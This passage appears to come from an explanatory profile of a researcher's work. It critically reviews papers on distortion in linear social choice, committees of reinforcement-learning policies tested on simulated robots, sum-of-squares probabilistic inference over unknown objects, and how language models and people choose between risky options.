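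Even the first row is weak evidence for changing how developers train reward models. Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals on the same rankings they used for fitting, and a method with 768 adjustable weights can fit those rankings closely without ranking new statements any better. They also limited the size of the Bradley-Terry weights and stopped the fitting after at most 100 steps, which may have put Bradley-Terry at a disadvantage. The experiment still shows that Bradley-Terry fitting can override unanimous preferences in real data, at least among groups of five.

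### From majorities to total satisfaction

The majority axiom is open to question because it ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose option A has features (1, 0) and option B has features (0, 1). Two voters have weights (0.51, 0.49) and a third has weights (0, 1). The majority prefers A, so the axiom requires A to rank first. But the three voters' total utility is 1.02 for A and 1.98 for B.

In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge and colleagues keep the linear model but judge rules by this total. Each rule uses only the voters' rankings. Its distortion is the highest possible ratio of the best available total to the total it achieves. Choosing A in the example gives a ratio of about 1.9. To keep the ratio finite, they assume that features and weights are non-negative and add up to one, and that each voter's weights are a mixture of the candidates' feature vectors.

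For candidates with *d* features, they prove that a rule without randomness can keep the distortion to the order of *d*³. The rule selects the candidate that scores highest on each feature, then has each person vote for a favorite among them. No rule without randomness can do better than the order of *d*². A rule that picks the winner partly by chance can achieve the order of √*d*, which is the best possible. None of these limits depends on the number of candidates.

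These are worst cases, so Ge and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that finds the option with the lowest distortion for a particular set of votes. They tested it on film ratings and a survey of opinions about abortion. It did better than the other rules, and its advantage seemed to grow with the number of features. Distortion fell as they added features, although the theoretical worst case rises. At least in these two datasets, asking people for rankings instead of numerical ratings worsened the choice less when the options were described in more detail.

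## Work since 2025 on groups of policies and on probabilistic reasoning

A single reward model gives everyone the same ranking, even when people want different things. Another approach is to train several systems and use whichever suits the case. Ge, Lanier and colleagues (2025) develop this idea for reinforcement learning in *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks* and test it on simulated robots. They presented the paper at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The co-authors include Vorobeychik and Chongjie Zhang, also at WashU. Ge is the first and corresponding author. Ge's CV marks papers that list their authors alphabetically, and this one isn't marked. In machine learning, the first author of a paper with non-alphabetical order usually did most of the work.

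### One good policy for most tasks

In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions in a series of situations and receives rewards. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A task consists of a reward function and a model of how the world responds to each action. Training one policy on very different tasks often goes badly because what helps with one task hurts another, a problem called negative transfer.

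A committee is a small set of policies, and its value for each task is the value of its best member on that task. Ge and colleagues fix the maximum size of the committee, K, and a tolerance, ε. They then look for the committee that gives as many tasks as possible at least one policy within ε of the best achievable reward.

Their example has five tasks, which require running at speeds of 10, 12, 20, 22 and 100. A policy succeeds if it comes within 1 of the target, so two policies aimed at 11 and 21 succeed at four of the five tasks. The usual clustering method, k-means, assigns every task to a group so as to minimize squared distances to the group averages. With two groups, it puts 100 on its own and the other four speeds together, with an average of 16. Policies aimed at those averages succeed only at 100. Grouping 100 with 20 and 22 instead gives an average of about 47, and a policy aimed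 at that speed fails at all three tasks.

The method has three steps:

1. Sample some tasks and describe each by a list of numbers.
2. Choose K representative points so that as many tasks as possible lie close to one of them, and group the tasks accordingly.
3. Train one policy for each group, with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

Grouping the tasks before training saves a lot of computing compared with some earlier methods, which alternated between training policies and regrouping tasks. In one experiment, training a single policy took about 40 hours on a graphics processor, while the grouping took about a second.

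This shortcut works if tasks with similar descriptions have similar rewards. If the rewards for two tasks never differ by more than *g* at any step, then over *h* steps the first task's best policy scores at most 2*gh* less on the second task than that task's best policy. The factor of 2 arises because switching from the first task to the second can lower the first policy's score by up to *gh* and raise the second policy's score by up to *gh*. The proof assumes that the world responds to actions the same way in both tasks.

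### Finding the groups

Finding the best groups is hard even when K is 1. Ge and colleagues prove this using the maximum clique problem, which is to find the largest set of people in a network who all know one another. They turn each person into a task that has as many features as there are people, so that a set of tasks can share a representative exactly when the corresponding people all know one another. No fast algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation to the largest clique unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

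The proof relies on having many features. When there are only a few, Ge and colleagues use a method called greedy intersection. It finds the range of targets that would satisfy each task, picks a point that lies in as many ranges as possible, removes the tasks that point satisfies, and repeats until it has K points. For the five speeds, the ranges are 9 to 11, 11 to 13, 19 to 21, 21 to 23 and 99 to 101, so 11 and 21 each satisfy two tasks. With several features, the method has to search combinations of ranges, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

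The published pseudocode has a small mistake at this point. It represents the covered tasks by their average, which can be farther from one of them than the tolerance allows. For example, speeds of 10, 10.5 and 12 have an average of 10.83, which is too far from 12. The midpoint between the lowest and highest speeds, 11, covers all three.

Greedy intersection covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the share that the best K points could cover, minus a large allowance for sampling error. With three policies and a 5 percent risk of failure, the formula requires about 2,070 sampled tasks to guarantee 44 percent coverage, even if perfect coverage is possible. With 100 tasks, the number in the running experiment below, it guarantees no coverage. The proof also treats the covered regions as if the algorithm had fixed them before seeing the sample. The standard fix for this makes the required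 number of tasks grow with the number of features.

For tasks with many features, Ge and colleagues replace the count of covered tasks with a smoother penalty, the sum of how far each task lies outside the tolerance. They prove that the two measures agree on the best solution if it covers every task, but otherwise the penalty can bring back the problem with outliers. For the five speeds, policies aimed at 11 and 21 have a penalty of 78, all from the task at 100. Policies aimed at 16 and 100 have a penalty of 16, although they succeed at one task instead of four. In the running and walking experiments, the search started from the greedy intersection solution, which makes this outcome less likely.

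### Results on simulated robots

The first experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A two-legged runner had to reach different speeds, and a humanoid had to move in different directions. Ge and colleagues used 100 tasks for training and another 100 for testing. The second experiments used Meta-World, a collection of 50 robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or hammering a nail. Ge and colleagues trained on 30 of these and tested on the other 20, a harder split than the usual 45 and 5. Since the robot-arm tasks have no natural numerical description, they used a small language model to turn a written description of each task into 50 numbers.

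The table shows results on new tasks after a short adaptation period, and higher numbers are better. For the committee, adaptation meant trying all three policies and keeping the one that earned the most.

| Test | Committee of three | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Runner, total reward | −54 | −138 |
| Humanoid, total reward | 2,087 | 1,706 |
| Robot arm, success rate | 60% | 44% |

Some of this advantage could come from having three policies to choose from, however they were trained, but the way the groups are formed also seems to matter. Early in training on Meta-World, committees succeeded 48 percent of the time with the new grouping, 33 percent with the best standard clustering method and 25 percent with random groups.

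The method is sensitive to its settings, however. In another robot-arm test, committees of one, two, three and four policies succeeded 31, 50, 62 and 35 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the best single-policy method. Ge and colleagues attribute the drop at four policies to having fewer training tasks in each group. They describe the results as "relatively robust" to small changes in the tolerance. This holds between 0.6 and 0.8, but lowering the tolerance from 0.6 to 0.5 cut the success rate from 60 to 25 percent.

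### When the tasks are people

Ge and colleagues suggest that conversational AI systems could use a small committee of policies. When the policies give substantially different responses to a prompt, the system can show several and "let the user choose the most appropriate," so the developer doesn't have to settle disagreements between users in advance. The researchers didn't test this, and it only helps if users can recognize the response that serves them best.

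They also write that the method "inherently promotes fairness" because a diverse range of tasks gets at least one effective policy. This claim is doubtful if each task represents a person. In the example with five speeds, the method succeeds by leaving the task at 100 without an effective policy. It would likewise leave people with rare needs without one whenever a policy for them would cover fewer people than another policy.

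In the paper's appendix, Ge and colleagues compare their grouping method with k-means on the runner and say that their method's advantage is clearest when "focusing on the welfare of the majority." K-means gave more even but mediocre results across tasks. They call this "an ideological difference" between the methods. A committee can serve more people than a single policy, but its designer still has to decide how much weight to give the people it leaves out.

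### Reasoning about unknown objects

Ge's other conference paper of 2025 is about probabilistic reasoning rather than preferences. In *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes*, Ge, Juba and Nilsson (2025) study how a computer can draw conclusions from general rules that hold with some probability. This is difficult because the rules may apply to objects the computer has never encountered, possibly infinitely many. The paper appeared at IJCAI, a general AI conference, and lists its authors alphabetically. It fits an interest in "integrating learning and reasoning" that Ge (2024) had listed on the homepage.

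Ge and colleagues use an example from Roman history to illustrate the problem. Under one rule, there is at least a 75 percent probability that two people in a love triangle over a third are at war with each other. Under another, everyone except Antony and Cleopatra is certain to be in a love triangle with Antony over Cleopatra. They ask how likely Octavian is to be at war with Antony.

Let W be 1 if they are at war and 0 if not, and let T be 1 if they are in the love triangle and 0 if not. By the first rule, the average of W × T is at least 0.75 times the average of T. By the second, the average of T is 1, so the average of W × T is at least 0.75. Subtracting W × T from W leaves W × (1 − T), which is always 0 or 1. It equals its own square, so its average can't be negative. The average of W, which is the probability of war, is therefore at least 0.75.

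The paper's method, called sum of squares, automates such proofs. To test a claim, the method looks for a combination of squares and known facts that contradicts the claim's opposite. A proof's degree is the maximum number of quantities it may multiply together. If the degree is fixed, a standard optimization technique called semidefinite programming can find the combination efficiently. The proof above has degree 4 because it squares a product of two quantities.

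The method is new in how it deals with unknown objects. The two rules treat Octavian and Cicero alike, so a proof about one also works for the other. Ge and colleagues show that the computer only has to consider the names in the rules and a few invented ones, as many as the largest number of variables in any rule. The rules here name two people and the first rule has three variables, so the computer considers five names and 5³ = 125 versions of the first rule instead of infinitely many.

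For a fixed degree and a fixed number of variables per rule, the method's running time grows polynomially with the number of rules and named objects. If the quantities are bounded, the method finds a proof of the chosen degree whenever one exists. Vaishak Belle's earlier method for open universes relies on a kind of counting that researchers believe is intractable for some rules with three variables.

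A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow, and the paper reports no experiments. Even the Roman example leads to a matrix with more than 11,000 rows. With six variables in a rule instead of three, the 125 versions become 262,144. The theorem requires the number of variables per rule to be fixed, although Ge and colleagues write at one point that the running time is polynomial in that number. Nobody knows in advance which degree a proof needs, and the hardest cases still take exponential time. If the computer finds no proof of degree 4, the claim may be false, or its proof may need a higher degree.

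The method also gives users no way to state that two events are independent. Suppose rain has a 50 percent chance on Saturday and a 50 percent chance on Sunday. Without further information, the chance of rain on both days could be anything from 0 to 50 percent, and the method gives that range even if the user knows that the two days are independent. Markov logic, a common alternative, uses the most evenly spread distribution that fits the facts, which gives 25 percent. The range is more useful to someone who needs a guarantee, for example to reject a scientific hypothesis.

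### Risky choices by language models

In 2026, besides the two papers on linear social choice, Ge returned to the study of choices with *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, written with Ryan Zhang and Vorobeychik. The paper compares how 20 language models and 360 American adults choose between risky options.

In an example from Ge's talk on the paper, the choice is between a certain gain of 3.5 and an 80 percent chance of gaining 5. The gamble is worth 4 on average, so a risk-neutral chooser takes it, but many people prefer the certain gain. If the gains become losses, the risk-neutral chooser accepts the certain loss, but many people gamble to avoid it. Ge and colleagues varied whether the options were framed as gains or losses, the order of the options, and whether the model had to explain its choice. They also replaced some stated probabilities with lists of past results, such as 5, 0, 5, 5, 5.

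Models optimized for mathematical reasoning often made risk-neutral choices and were less affected by presentation than conversational models were. Lists of past results made the models' choices more like people's and less risk-neutral. Ge and colleagues conclude that tests using only stated probabilities may overstate how rational language models are. But a short list only roughly indicates the underlying probability, so some of the change may be a sensible response to uncertainty. Asking for a one-sentence explanation often moved choices closer to risk neutrality, though asking for a mathematical explanation was sometimes less effective at this.

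They described each chooser by fitting versions of prospect theory, a psychological model in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and distort probabilities. The standard version has one number for the weight of losses and another for how consistently the chooser picks the option with the higher value. When all the options are losses, doubling either number has the same effect, so the two can't be estimated separately. Their main model therefore omits the weight on losses and uses separate consistency numbers for gains and losses.

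The paper won an Outstanding Paper award in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a major conference on language technology. Suhl (2026), in *CSE faculty, students win ACL Outstanding Paper award*, a WashU news item, still describes Ge as a doctoral student. Name searches on 6 December 2026 found no later paper, doctoral thesis or change of post. They may have missed something because indexes can lag. In early July, for example, ML Anthology listed nothing by Ge from 2026, not even the prize-winning paper.
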